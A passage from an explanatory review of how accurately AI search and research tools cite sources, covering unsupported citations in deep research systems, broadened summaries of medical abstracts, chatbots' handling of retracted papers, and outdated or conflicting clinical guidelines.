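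For these reasons, the exact percentages are uncertain, especially in the depth experiment. There is stronger evidence that citations match a claim's topic more often than they support the claim, because teams using other methods have also found this.

### Medical answers and commercial research tools

Wu, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?*, built a pipeline called SourceCheckup and had doctors check it. They took 400 pages each from the Mayo Clinic's patient site, the doctors' reference UpToDate and a Reddit forum where people ask doctors questions. GPT-4 wrote one question from each page, and the researchers put all 1,200 questions to five systems. They then split the answers into single statements, so that a sentence giving the rate of an iron-overload disease as 28.4% in men and 1.2% in women became two.

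They then compared every statement with every source in the same answer and accepted it if any source supported it. This is more lenient than PwC's method because it doesn't penalize a citation attached to the wrong sentence. GPT-4 with web search still provided support for only 69% of its statements, although 99% of its links worked. Every statement was supported in 54% of its answers. That share was close to 80% for questions from the Mayo Clinic pages but around 30% for those from Reddit, where the questions are more open-ended and one page rarely covers the whole answer.

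GPT-4 gave no source in more than a fifth of its answers, so some of this shortfall isn't miscitation. But the judging is more convincing than in the PwC test. The model judge agreed with the majority verdict of three doctors 88% of the time, while the doctors agreed with one another 85% of the time. Doctors also reviewed 110 cases in which the judge had found no support, and they confirmed 105. The study's weakness is that the models it tested are old, dating from January 2024.

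*DeepTRACE* (Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested nine commercial search and research tools on 303 questions in August 2025. It measured two easily confused quantities separately. *Citation accuracy* is the share of citations whose source supports the sentence. The *unsupported* share is the proportion of relevant statements that none of the listed sources support, whether or not the tool cited anything for them. A tool that cites rarely but carefully could therefore have high citation accuracy and still have a large share of unsupported statements.

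GPT-5's deep research mode did best, with 79.1% citation accuracy and 12.5% of relevant statements unsupported. In ordinary web search mode, GPT-5's citation accuracy was 31.4%, and 58.9% of relevant statements were unsupported. The mode that searches more was far more reliable, which seems to conflict with the PwC depth experiment. But the two modes may differ in many ways besides the number of searches, so neither study isolates the effect of searching.

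The worst figure in *DeepTRACE*, 97.5% unsupported for Perplexity's deep research mode, is hard to believe. By the paper's averages, a Perplexity report contained about six citations, of which 58% were accurate, or three or four per report. But if 97.5% of relevant statements were unsupported, a report would average far less than one supported relevant statement. For both figures to be right, most of the accurate citations would have to belong to statements that the judge had classed as irrelevant. The judge's decisions on support also correlated only moderately with people's (0.62, where 1 is perfect agreement). The broad ranking may hold, but the individual percentages should be treated with caution.

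### Where the support gets lost

Models with web search are good at finding single facts. *HalluHard* (2026) reports that GPT-5 with search answered 95.1% of the short questions in SimpleQA correctly. Citation errors arise when a system has to combine many pages into one text and keep track of which page each claim came from.

In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) looked for the source of unsupported claims in three open-source deep research systems. Each system divides the work among several agents, which are separate runs of a language model with different jobs. A searcher condenses the pages it finds, a researcher turns the results into notes with citations, and an orchestrator assembles the final report. One of the systems also has a reporter that writes the chapters. By comparing what each agent wrote with what it had received, Hirsch and Wan's team could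 trace an unsupported sentence in the report back to the agent that introduced the fault.

Agents that handled one page at a time made few mistakes. In Nvidia's AI-Q system, 4% of the extracts taken from single pages had a fault. When it summarised all the results of a search together, 62% of the sentences had a fault, as did 71% of those in the researcher agent's notes. Model quality also matters, because AI-Q used a small model for its researcher and a much stronger one for its orchestrator.

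In the finished reports, citations supported 58.7% of AI-Q's claims that needed one. Most of the errors in those reports (85%) began with the orchestrator. In about 70% of the orchestrator's errors, the information was in its notes, but it left out the citation, kept only some of the citations it needed, or used a note that had none. The right source for such a claim may still be in the system's records. The second system, MS-Agent, supported 28.5% of its claims, partly because some of its citations pointed to its internal notes, which readers could not access.

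TrajectoryKit, the third system, used a small model throughout and supported only 7.1% of its claims. Inventions made up 95% of its errors. Typically, the orchestrator fabricated a precise statistic and attached it to a real source that doesn't contain it. This is the more dangerous fault because an exact number next to a real source looks copied from it.

A later agent can also spread an error that an earlier one made. In one chain that Hirsch and colleagues describe, a searcher fabricated a claim, and the researcher and the orchestrator both passed it on faithfully. Comparing the report with the notes would not have revealed the error, so finding it required checking the source page.

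The team tried two repairs on AI-Q. One gave the orchestrator extracts from the original pages instead of the researcher's notes, and the other added an instruction not to use uncited information. Each raised the share of supported claims from about 65% to 70% on a set of 50 questions, but the standard errors are around four points, so some of that gain could be chance. The tracing is also imperfect, since its model judge matched human verdicts on only 76% of 50 sentences.

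### Summaries that widen the finding

A pass-or-fail test handles overstatement badly, because much of an overstated claim matches its source. Leung and colleagues noticed this in their own labels, where at least one judge gave half a mark in 29% of the disputed cases, even though the only options were "yes" and "no".

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, studied overstatement in 4,900 summaries by ten models. They looked for three ways a summary can widen a conclusion. It can turn a result about particular patients into one about a whole category of people or treatments, change a result from the past tense to the present, or turn a finding into a recommendation.

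In one example, the original abstract reported that either of two weekly doses of the diabetes drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, with no effect on body mass index. LLaMA 3.3 called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for young people with the disease. This summary omits the doses, the 26 weeks and the placebo, and adds a claim about safety that the abstract's conclusion doesn't make. A hurried checker could easily pass the sentence because the drug, the disease and the direction of the result are all correct.

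Of the study's 100 medical abstracts, 20 already contained a broad conclusion of one of these kinds. The table shows how many of the summaries contained one, first with a plain request and then with an instruction not to introduce inaccuracies.

| Summaries of 100 medical abstracts | Plain request | Told to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
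| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |

Asking for accuracy made three of the four models widen claims more. Peters and Chin-Yee guess that mentioning inaccuracy may make it more likely, much as telling people not to think of an elephant makes them think of one, but they didn't test this. They also suggest that people who rate answers during training prefer confident, broad statements. Setting the model's temperature, which controls how random its word choice is, to zero reduced the widening.

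Some of the widened claims the researchers counted are harmless. One abstract reported that drinking caffeinated coffee "did not result in" significantly more of a type of extra heartbeat, and a summary stated that it "does not significantly increase" them. The change from past to present tense widens the claim, though many medical editors would accept it. The researchers didn't judge whether other evidence justified the broader statements, so the table measures departure from the source and provides little evidence of how many summaries would mislead a doctor.

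The comparison with human writers is more informative, because Peters and Chin-Yee coded both sets of summaries the same way. For 100 medical articles, they also had summaries by experts from *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts', though this doesn't mean broad conclusions were 4.85 times as frequent. The experts' summaries were not significantly broader than the articles. Press offices, which have more reason to exaggerate, might have done worse than these experts. The study also includes no models newer than March 2025.

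### How often people misquote their sources

Long before language models, F. J. Ingelfinger, a former editor of *The New England Journal of Medicine*, warned readers that the sources cited in medical articles may be "misquoted, inapplicable, unreliable and occasionally even imaginary" (quoted in *Accuracy of cited “facts” in medical research articles*).

Baethge and Jergas (2025), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine*, combined 46 studies that compared about 32,000 statements in medical texts with the works they cited. They estimate that 16.9% of the statements were wrong in some way and 8.0% seriously wrong. In one serious error, a text claimed that immediate memory is intact in Korsakoff's syndrome but cited sources that never mention the syndrome. In a minor error, "42 abscesses in 40 patients" became 42 patients. The statements date from 1984 to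 2022, so hardly any of them can have been written with ChatGPT, and the error rate did not improve over that period.

Their earlier review, *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles*, had put the total error rate at 25.4%. Much of the difference comes from how the rate was calculated. Some studies reported only how many references they had checked, not how many times those references were cited. Because authors often cite the same reference more than once, dividing the errors by the number of references inflates the rate. With the new method, the studies in the earlier review give a rate of 17.0%.

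The best systems' failure rates don't look very different from these human figures. About 21% of the citations from GPT-5's deep research mode failed in *DeepTRACE*, and 23% of those from Claude Opus 4.5 failed in the PwC test. GPT-5.4's rate, 52%, was about three times the human estimate. The comparison is rough, because the human studies mostly cover articles that had passed peer review, and people judged the errors. The models wrote unedited reports from web pages, and the judges were other models, which could fail a citation for being uncertain. None of the human studies counted claims that lacked a needed citation, which account for some of the low scores in SourceCheckup and in Hirsch and colleagues' systems.

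## What happens when a source has been retracted?

A retracted paper's findings may still be correct. *Does ChatGPT Ignore Article Retractions and Other Reliability Concerns?* (Thelwall, Lehtisaari and colleagues, 2025) lists the main causes of retraction as plagiarism, duplicate publication, ethical violations, misconduct and mistakes. If a journal retracts a paper because its authors had already published it elsewhere, the result may be sound, and a writer can cite the other version. A paper retracted for fraud or a serious mistake no longer counts as evidence.

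### How journals record a retraction

The journal publishes a notice. Some journals put it in place of the article and keep the article's DOI, while others publish it separately with its own DOI. *Retraction* (Al Furaikh, Alzahrani and colleagues, 2024), for example, retracts a case report on a rare cause of abdominal pain. It has its own entry in PubMed, the American government's index of medical literature, and its text gives the DOI of the retracted article. A program that has only the article's DOI must find a record that links the article to the notice.

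Publishers also label the articles themselves, but not uniformly. MIT Technology Review's *AI models are using material from retracted scientific papers* (2025) quotes Caitlin Bakker, an expert on research tools at the University of Regina, who lists "correction", "erratum", "expression of concern" and "retracted" among the labels in use. Each can appear for many reasons.

The news site Retraction Watch compiles a database of retractions by hand, with the reason for each, and Crossref distributes it free of charge. Ivan Oransky, who cofounded Retraction Watch, avoids calling the database comprehensive because nobody has the resources to make it so. Scopus, Elsevier's index, flags retracted articles but doesn't record why the journal withdrew them. When Thelwall and colleagues merged the Scopus and Retraction Watch lists, they had 56,705 DOIs and couldn't remove all the duplicates. Some articles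 appeared under two DOIs, and some titles didn't match because one database had garbled a Greek letter.

Information about retractions is public but scattered, and it can fail to reach the reader. The model may not have learned of the retraction in training, a search tool's index may be out of date, or the user may upload a PDF with no warning on it.

### What models learn about retractions

Thelwall and colleagues chose 217 articles that had drawn heavy attention in the news, on Wikipedia and on social media, to maximize the chance that ChatGPT had information about their problems. Journals had retracted about four fifths of them, and the rest had corrections, expressions of concern or public criticism. In September 2024 the team gave GPT-4o mini each title and abstract 30 times and asked it to grade the research on the one-to-four-star scale that British universities use. None of the 6,510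 assessments mentioned a retraction or a relevant error. Almost three quarters of the articles averaged between three stars ("internationally excellent") and four ("world leading").

The team never asked whether a paper had been withdrawn because, as Thelwall told The Scientist, "that's not what a user would do". The zero therefore shows that the model didn't mention retractions unprompted, but it may still have had the information. For two further articles, the researchers accidentally pasted in the retraction notice instead of the abstract, and those scored 1.01 and 1.13 stars. Perhaps the model scored them low because the notices reported retractions, but a notice contains no research to grade and might have scored badly anyway.

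They also took 61 claims from retracted articles and asked ChatGPT ten times whether each was true. About two thirds of the answers were at least partly positive, and only 1% called the claim false. One of the claims was that *Acinonyx kurteni* is the earliest known cheetah. The only fossil of that species is a forgery, and the journal retracted the article in 2012. Most of the other claims are harder to judge, since a retracted claim may be true, false or unproven. The two-thirds figure therefore isn't an error rate. ChatGPT was more careful about some health topics. It expressed doubt in all ten answers for five claims, three of them about COVID-19.

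In a later study, *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, Thelwall (2026) asked three models directly whether 161 of the same well-known articles had been retracted. All of them had been, before October 2023. The models had no web access, but their training data extend to mid-2024, so they should have had time to learn about these retractions. They still answered that most of the articles had not been retracted: 82% for GPT OSS 120B, 84% for Gemma 3 27B and 88% for DeepSeek R1. They often gave the reason that nothing in the title or abstract indicated a retraction, which suggests that they were checking the text they were given and not drawing on anything they had learned.

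The models had still learned something about which articles were retracted. All three identified the same 14 as retracted, when chance would have produced agreement on about one at most. But their explanations were unreliable even when the verdict was right. Gemma, for instance, attributed the retraction of a famous paper on superconductivity to "data fabrication". The official notice states only that the paper did not accurately reflect where the materials came from, how the authors took the measurements or processed the data.

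The models rarely described valid papers as retracted. Thelwall tested them on 34,070 articles from eight journals. Given only the title and abstract, they made 28 false claims of retraction and gave about 48,800 correct answers. With the full text they made 55 false claims, although nearly half of the full-text checks produced no usable answer. Some of the false claims included a complete, invented retraction notice. One notice contained the wrong journal name, an accusation that the article had copied from three earlier papers, and a DOI ending in "xxxx".

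Because retracted papers are rare, even a false alarm rate of about 0.06% can make most warnings false. Suppose journals have retracted 100 of the 100,000 articles in a collection. At the average rates in this test, the models would correctly flag about 15 of those 100 and wrongly flag about 57 of the others, so roughly four in five warnings would be false. The retracted articles in the test were famous, so the true figure might be worse. The false alarms also aren't a useful hint that something else is wrong with a paper. When Thelwall asked the same models to look for "clear errors", Gemma reported them in at least 97% of the articles from every journal.

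Chatbots are far more likely to wrongly flag a valid paper as retracted when its author has a bad reputation. Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study* describes a test in which Konradin Metze and colleagues gave 21 chatbots a list of 132 papers. The list included 50 retracted papers by Joachim Boldt, a German researcher with an exceptional number of retractions, 50 of his papers that still stand, and others by different people called J. Boldt. On average, the chatbots identified fewer than half of the retracted papers. They wrongly flagged almost 18% of Boldt's valid papers but only about 4.5% of those by his namesakes, so they may have been relying partly on the author's name. Three months later, several chatbots had begun to give vaguer answers, such as "worth double-checking", which still left the user to check whether the paper had been retracted.

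### Tools that can search

A tool with web access could find the notice however little the model remembers. In *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, Hammer and colleagues (2026) at the Medical University of Graz tested nine free tools between June and September 2025, including three built for researchers (SciSpace, ScienceOS and Consensus). They used 15 retracted articles: the ten most cited, and the five that journals had retracted most recently. For each article they gave every tool five tasks:

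1. Give an overview of publications on the article's keywords.
2. List relevant articles on those keywords.
3. Summarise the article, given its title and authors.
4. Is the article retracted?
5. Why is it retracted?

A tool failed the overview or the list if it included the retracted article without a warning. The researchers asked each question twice to check whether the answers changed.

| Tool | All five right (of 15 articles) | Retracted article in overview or list without warning (of 15) | Rating changed on repeat (of 75 questions) |
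|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5 | 8 | 3 | 5 |
| Claude | 7 | 6 | 12 |
| ChatGPT 4 | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| Gemini | 6 | 3 | 12 |
| Perplexity | 5 | 6 | 17 |
| Microsoft Copilot | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| Consensus | 0 | 6 | 19 |
| ScienceOS | 0 | 6 | 8 |
| SciSpace | 0 | 8 | 7 |

The scoring is strict: a tool failed an article if any of its five answers was wrong, and "controversial" or "heavily criticized" counted as wrong because neither description makes clear that the journal withdrew the paper. This is fair for someone compiling evidence, but it makes the first column look worse than the individual answers probably were. If the five answers were independent, a tool that was right 88% of the time would get all five right for only 53% of articles, which is ChatGPT 5's score.

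The zeros for the research tools are also less serious than they look, because a tool that reads articles but not retraction notices can't explain a retraction and would fail the last question every time. In the overviews and lists, Consensus and ScienceOS did no worse than Claude or Perplexity. But a tool could pass those two tasks by failing to find the article, and the researchers couldn't distinguish that from a deliberate exclusion.

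With only fifteen articles, the 95% confidence interval for ChatGPT 5's rate runs from about 27% to 79%. Its lead over Claude could therefore be due to chance. ChatGPT 4 wrote the keywords for the first two tasks, which may have helped the ChatGPT models. Hammer and colleagues checked this by having other chatbots write keywords too, and 68% to 78% of the keywords overlapped. The bigger limitation is that the test covered free tools from mid-2025, such as Claude 3.5 and Gemini 2.5, so its scores can't be carried over to paid or current versions.

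Users are better served when they ask for a specific study. Yao, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *AI misuse of retracted literature*, collected 93 retracted papers on stem cells and turned each conclusion into a question of the form "Which study concludes that...?" The right answer was therefore to name the retracted paper and include a warning. ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, drew on a retracted paper in 74 answers and gave a warning in 46 or 47 of them (the table and the text differ). Grok 3 drew on one in 69 answers, or 53 according to one figure in the text, and gave a warning in 32. DeepSeek-v3 used only one retracted paper, but it invented references in 82 of its 93 answers.

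Weikuan Gu, one of the authors, had earlier run a similar test with 21 retracted papers on medical imaging. According to MIT Technology Review, ChatGPT referred to retracted papers in five answers and advised caution in three. Hammer and colleagues contradict this account, attributing a much higher figure to the same study, over 70% of prompts without a warning.

In June 2025, MIT Technology Review then asked four research tools questions based on those 21 papers. Consensus cited 18 of the retracted papers, Ai2 ScholarQA 17, Perplexity 11 and Elicit five. None noted the retractions. Christian Salem, a cofounder of Consensus, admitted that his company had lacked good retraction data. It began to combine data from publishers, aggregators, its own web crawling and Retraction Watch, and in August the tool cited only five of the papers. Hammer and colleagues tested the July version, so their result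 may predate the fix. Elicit said it removed papers that the research catalogue OpenAlex had flagged and was still adding other sources. Ai2 said its tool did not detect retractions automatically. Perplexity said it does not claim to be "100% accurate".

The fall from 18 to five is the best evidence that stale data, not the model's reasoning, caused most of Consensus's failures. Aaron Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, found the same thing on a smaller scale. In *How should academic retrieval augmented generation (RAG) systems handle retracted works? (II)*, he compared two retracted papers from 2020. The first was a notorious study of mentorship in science that many later articles had discussed. The second was retracted in 2021 with hardly any comment beyond a post on Retraction Watch. The research tool Undermind caught only the second retraction, because only that paper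 had "RETRACTED" in the title Undermind had on file. Ai2 ScholarQA caught only the first. Tay suspects that it had picked up the retraction from articles criticising the paper, and there were no such articles about the second.

OpenAI's and Gemini's deep research agents caught both retractions because they search the open web and found the Retraction Watch post. Two papers are too few to establish a rate, but retractions with little publicity are more typical, and most of the studies here used famous papers.

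### Uploaded PDFs

A saved PDF doesn't change when the paper is retracted. Many PDFs have a small "Check for updates" badge that links to the article's current status, but few readers click it, and a program that extracts the text won't. Tay uploaded a retracted paper to Google's NotebookLM, OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro and asked for a summary. None of the summaries included a warning about the retraction, even when he uploaded a copy with "RETRACTED" stamped across the page in bold.

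The models could detect the retraction stamp if Tay asked whether the paper was retracted. Thelwall found something similar by accident. Three of his supposedly valid articles had "RETRACTED:" at the start of the title, and the models got eight of nine answers right when they had the full text and a direct question. But a user who asks that question is already suspicious and could look the paper up in less time. Tay advises developers to extract the DOI from every uploaded file, look it up, and warn the user if the paper has been retracted, even if the file doesn't show it.

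### What a lookup can and cannot catch

A live lookup does the same for every reference in an answer. The software checks each DOI against current retraction data and removes or labels any match. This deals with most of the failures above, because it works whatever the model learned in training and however old the PDF is, as long as somebody has recorded the retraction. Hammer and colleagues also favour checking after the model has written its answer, because developers can't remove a retracted paper from a model that has already learned from it.

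However, the result of the lookup has to reach the reader. In Tay's first test, the search engine Scite listed the mentorship paper as retracted, but Scite's assistant summarised it without mentioning the retraction. Tay recommends excluding retracted papers by default, as Scopus AI does, and using ordinary code to label them when a user wants to see them, so that the warning doesn't depend on the model. Excluding them entirely would be a mistake in a general chatbot, because a historian of the vaccine scare, for example, needs to find Andrew Wakefield's 1998 paper on autism, labelled as retracted.

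A lookup also needs a reference. One of the retracted claims in Thelwall and colleagues' set was "Green coffee extract reduces obesity". If a model states that from memory without a citation, there is no DOI to check. A lookup can also miss a claim that reaches the model through a review or an encyclopedia article that relied on the retracted paper, because the review or article itself has not been retracted.

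The larger gap is bad papers that nobody has retracted, because a retraction lookup will not flag them. In 2025 the journal *Medicine* published a case report about a healthy man whose heart was in his abdomen. The Scientist's *Tin Man Syndrome Paper Retracted, Author Admits to Fake Report* describes how readers traced it to an April Fools' joke from 2015. The journal retracted it on 22 August, a week after press coverage began, along with five other case reports by overlapping groups of authors. The reason given in the notice, quoted by Retraction Watch (2025), is that the authors could not provide "the necessary documentation".

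In early 2024, Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, and her team invented a disease called bixonimania, a darkening of the eyelids supposedly caused by blue light from screens. They described it in two blog posts and two preprints (papers posted online without peer review). She explains the experiment in Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*. One preprint, *Bixonimania*, is credited to the fictitious Izgubljenovic, Thurberg and Deep (2024). The first author's name translates roughly as "the Lying Loser", and the acknowledgements thank colleagues on the Starship Enterprise. The abstract gives the wavelength of the blue light as 500 to 700 nanometres, which is actually the range from green to red.

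Chatbots described the invented disease bixonimania as real. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* reports that in April 2024 Microsoft's Copilot called it "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", and that Google's Gemini attributed it to too much blue light. Some of these answers were responses to questions that named the disease. When Osmanovic Thunström gave only symptoms, the chatbots first suggested conjunctivitis and allergies, then bixonimania after she had ruled those out and mentioned screens. The experiment demonstrates a weakness, but she didn't measure how common it is.

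She attributes the result largely to training data collected from the web. For Copilot, live search seems a more likely source, because it was describing the disease within weeks of the first blog post. If so, access to current information did not prevent the error and may have caused it.

People also took the invented disease for a real one. Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra (2024), in *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact*, a study of 250 patients with dark circles under their eyes, called bixonimania "an emerging form" of the condition and cited one of the preprints. Later searches could then find the disease mentioned in a peer-reviewed journal, *Cureus*. *Cureus* retracted the study in March 2026, and the preprint server withdrew *Bixonimania* on 10 April, after 23 months online. Until then, a lookup would have shown no problem with the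 preprint, even though its methods section said it was entirely made up.

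## What happens when sources conflict or are out of date?

Journals publish a notice when they retract a paper, but an old treatment guideline often stays online, unmarked, after its publisher has replaced it. A model can quote the old guideline accurately and still give a patient the wrong dose, even if the guideline was right when it came out. Two current sources can also give incompatible answers.

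### Why search mixes old and new

Most RAG systems convert each passage into an embedding, a long list of numbers that reflects its subject and wording. They do the same to the user's question and return the passages with the closest embeddings. This works well for finding the right topic but poorly for choosing between versions of one document, which share their topic and nearly all their words. *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) gives the example of a policy that changes from "30 days" to "60 days". Both versions are almost equally close to a question about the time limit, so their order is nearly arbitrary. If the system passes only the top few passages to the model and they all come from one version, the model does not receive the conflicting text.

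Naming the version in the question may not help a search find the right page. Stuhlmann, Mathitharan and colleagues (2025), in *VersionRAG*, asked for the default value of a setting in version 2.0 of PyTorch, a programming library. The setting first appeared in version 2.1. The search ranked the 2.0 page last of seven because the pages for later versions describe the setting and so match the question more closely.

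Sometimes a document that replaces an older one is worded so differently that the search misses it. *Controlling Authority Retrieval* (Bacellar, 2026) gives an example from software security. An engineer asks whether a known flaw is still unpatched. The original warning matches the question almost word for word, while the note announcing the patch uses the word "release" and ranks 420th in a collection of 2,300 documents. With ordinary search, GPT-4o-mini answered 39% of the questions about patched flaws by stating that no patch existed.

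Bacellar ran a similar test on American drug records, treating a recall notice as a replacement for the drug's approval. A search passed if its top five documents gave the right answer and included a replacement for any outdated document among them. Ordinary search passed on 6.4% of questions. A two-stage search, which finds a relevant document and then looks for later ones about the same drug, passed on 77.4%. But most real recalls cover particular batches and leave the drug's approval in force, so a system that followed the test's rule would wrongly report that many drugs had lost their approval. The second stage needs a correct rule for which document replaces which, and people who know the field have to write it.

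### A worked example with three kidney limits

Suppose a hospital is testing tamoravine, the invented drug from earlier, in adults with reduced kidney function, and the trial's documents give conflicting rules for who may join. Doctors measure kidney function with the eGFR, which uses a blood test to estimate how fast the kidneys filter blood. A lower eGFR means worse function.

| Document | Lowest eGFR for enrolment | History |
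|---|---|---|
| Protocol, version 2 | 45 | In force at this hospital since January |
| Amendment 1 | 30 | The sponsor issues it in March, and this hospital's ethics committee approves it on 2 June |
| Public registry entry | 40 | The limit comes from an early draft. Someone edited the entry in April to correct a phone number |

On 12 May, a trial coordinator whose patient has an eGFR of 38 asks an AI assistant for the lowest value the trial accepts. The assistant retrieves all three documents and could answer in at least four ways.

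| What the assistant does | Its answer | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Picks one silently | "30." | The coordinator enrols the patient three weeks too early |
| Blends them | "Usually 45, but you can consider patients down to 30." | The coordinator follows a rule that is in none of the documents |
| Reports the conflict | "The protocol gives 45, Amendment 1 gives 30 and the registry gives 40." | The coordinator has the facts but must work out which limit applies |
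| Asks which version governs | "45 under version 2, or 30 under Amendment 1. Has your ethics committee approved the amendment?" | The coordinator checks, finds that it hasn't, and does not enrol the patient |

Asking is right here because the three documents don't settle the question and the coordinator can look up the missing fact in a minute. If the assistant had the hospital's approval records, it should answer 45 and mention that an amendment is pending. Answering 45 without comment would also have been correct on 12 May, but the same answer would be wrong in June, and the coordinator would have no way to notice.

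Das, Beigi and colleagues (2026) note in *AMEND++* that trial teams must follow a protocol exactly as approved. The amendment therefore applies only from the date of the approval that puts it into force at this hospital. A rule such as "use the newest document" would select the registry entry, because of the phone number, and "use the newest protocol document" would select the amendment before it was in force.

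Das and colleagues collected the history of 161,970 drug trials on ClinicalTrials.gov, the American public registry. About 37% had changed their eligibility criteria at least once, and those trials had changed them 2.9 times on average. Some of these edits only fixed typos or formatting. The team used a language model and human annotators to exclude such edits in a subset of 64,641 trials, and 36% of those trials had still changed their criteria. These are changes to registry entries, so they don't show how often an entry disagreed with the protocol in force.

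### What contradictory abstracts do to an answer

In *Contradictions in Context*, Javadi, Mirabi and colleagues (2025) tested how models handle conflicting medical evidence. They took 1,476 medicines from Australia's drug regulator, the Therapeutic Goods Administration, and asked six standard questions about each, such as how to use it and what side effects it has. The reference answers came from the regulator's patient leaflets. The models had to answer from PubMed abstracts published between 1975 and 2025.

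For each question, the team gathered up to 20 abstracts from different years. A classifier then estimated how likely similar sentences from each pair of abstracts were to contradict each other. Each model answered from five abstracts at a time: those most similar to the question, those that contradicted the rest most, or those that contradicted the rest least. The scores below measure how many words an answer shares with the leaflet, from 0 to 1.

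| Model | Most similar | Least contradictory | Most contradictory | Fall from most similar to most contradictory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.163 | 0.140 | 0.131 | 20% |
| Med-LLaMA3 8B | 0.156 | 0.137 | 0.134 | 14% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.114 | 0.100 | 0.098 | 14% |
| Gemma 3 (270M) | 0.066 | 0.064 | 0.060 | 9% |
| Falcon3 7B | 0.154 | 0.151 | 0.148 | 4% |

The paper reports that scores fell by an average of 18.2%, but the average fall calculated from its own scores is about 12%. It also calls GPT-OSS the most consistent model, although Falcon3's scores fell much less.

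Even 12% overstates the effect of contradiction. The team chose both the most and the least contradictory abstracts without regard to how well they matched the question, so comparing either set with the most similar abstracts mixes the effect of contradiction with that of relevance. The formula for "most similar" also gave extra weight to recent abstracts. It is fairer to compare the least and the most contradictory sets, and the average fall between them is only about 4%. Most of the larger fall seems to come from giving the models less relevant abstracts.

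Shared words are also a weak measure of whether medical advice is right. An answer that changes "take with food" to "take without food" keeps nearly all its overlap with the leaflet. The study suggests that contradictory evidence does some harm to small open models, but it doesn't show how often they gave wrong advice. It also didn't compare old abstracts with new ones directly, so it didn't measure the harm from outdated evidence.

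### Models remember the advice but not its date

Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested outdated knowledge more directly in *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*. They started with about 23,000 candidate articles from a free medical archive and used language models to link successive guidelines from the same organisation on the same topic. One series covers the Korean obesity society's guidelines from 2018 to 2024, when new drugs changed the recommended treatment. The team looked for recommendations that differed between an older and a newer version, had a second model check each difference, and turned the 721 that passed into multiple-choice questions.

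Each question had five options: the current recommendation, the outdated one, two plausible wrong answers and "I don't know". These are the results for five of the 14 models, which answered without searching:

| Model | Current | Outdated | Wrong under both | "I don't know" | Invalid answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 71.1% | 16.9% | 3.1% | 0.0% | 9.0% |
| GPT-5 | 70.7% | 15.1% | 2.9% | 2.5% | 8.9% |
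| Llama 3.1 8B | 54.9% | 25.3% | 14.0% | 5.6% | 0.2% |
| MedGemma 27B | 53.7% | 15.6% | 6.3% | 24.4% | 0.1% |
| GPT-4o | 45.0% | 7.6% | 1.7% | 36.7% | 9.1% |

GPT-4o looks worst mainly because it often declined to answer. When it did choose between the current and outdated recommendations, it chose the current one 86% of the time, compared with 82% for GPT-5.

Accuracy was gradually lower for more recent guidelines, with no sharp drop at the training cutoff. Guan and colleagues suggest that older guidelines have had more time to collect citations, so they appear more often in training text. If so, a model can be out of date on a guideline that came out well before its training ended.

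When the question named the older guideline and asked what it had recommended, the models were only 25% to 54% as accurate as they were on current guidelines. Such questions matter to someone reviewing whether a patient's treatment in 2019 met the standards of the time, though not to a nurse choosing today's dose.

In another test, the team asked whether a statement matched the latest guideline as of each year from 2000 to 2026. GPT-5 switched from the old advice to the new in the right year, with no stray answers, in only 3.6% of cases. The test is very strict because tracing one change takes 54 yes-or-no answers. A model that got each answer right 95% of the time, independently, would produce a perfect sequence only about 6% of the time. The team also expected a "yes" to the old advice in years before the old guideline existed. The low score is therefore weak evidence that GPT-5 has no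 sense of when the advice changed.

Search tools did not always help. In this part of the study, GPT-5's score with the ToolUniverse package rose from 79.7% to 85.3% on current guidelines and from 37.7% to 51.9% on older ones. With another package, Biomni, its score on current guidelines fell to 76.6%. In one failure that the team examined, the model had found the right guideline, but a web search had added other documents that disagreed with it. The team attributes the wrong answer to this conflict, which is plausible, but they didn't rerun the question without the extra documents.

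A model may also recognise a recommendation but fail to name its source. In *A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence*, Tan, Dai and colleagues (2026) put 32,155 recommendations into simulated medical conversations. Eight models recognised between 71% and 90% of them but named the right guideline for 4% to 30%. Without the guideline's name, someone who gets the advice can't easily check whether a newer edition exists.

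### When both guidelines are current

Dates don't help when two organisations disagree at the same time. Xie and Du (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Resolution of Recommendation Conflicts in Multimorbidity Clinical Guidelines*, point to two guidelines from 2023 that directly contradict each other on giving empagliflozin to patients with an eGFR between 30 and 45. Empagliflozin is an SGLT2 inhibitor, a class of drugs used for diabetes, heart failure and kidney disease. In the tamoravine trial, an approval determines which limit applies, but there is no such rule for choosing between two medical societies. An assistant should therefore report both positions, say who holds each, and leave the decision to the doctor.

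To do that, the system first has to detect the conflict. Xie and Du built a detector and tried it on 12 Chinese guidelines covering SGLT2 inhibitors. A language model rewrites each recommendation as a rule with a condition and an action, such as "if the patient has diabetes and an eGFR of 30 to 45, recommend the drug". A logic program then reports a conflict if a patient could meet the conditions of two rules at once and one rule allows a drug that the other forbids.

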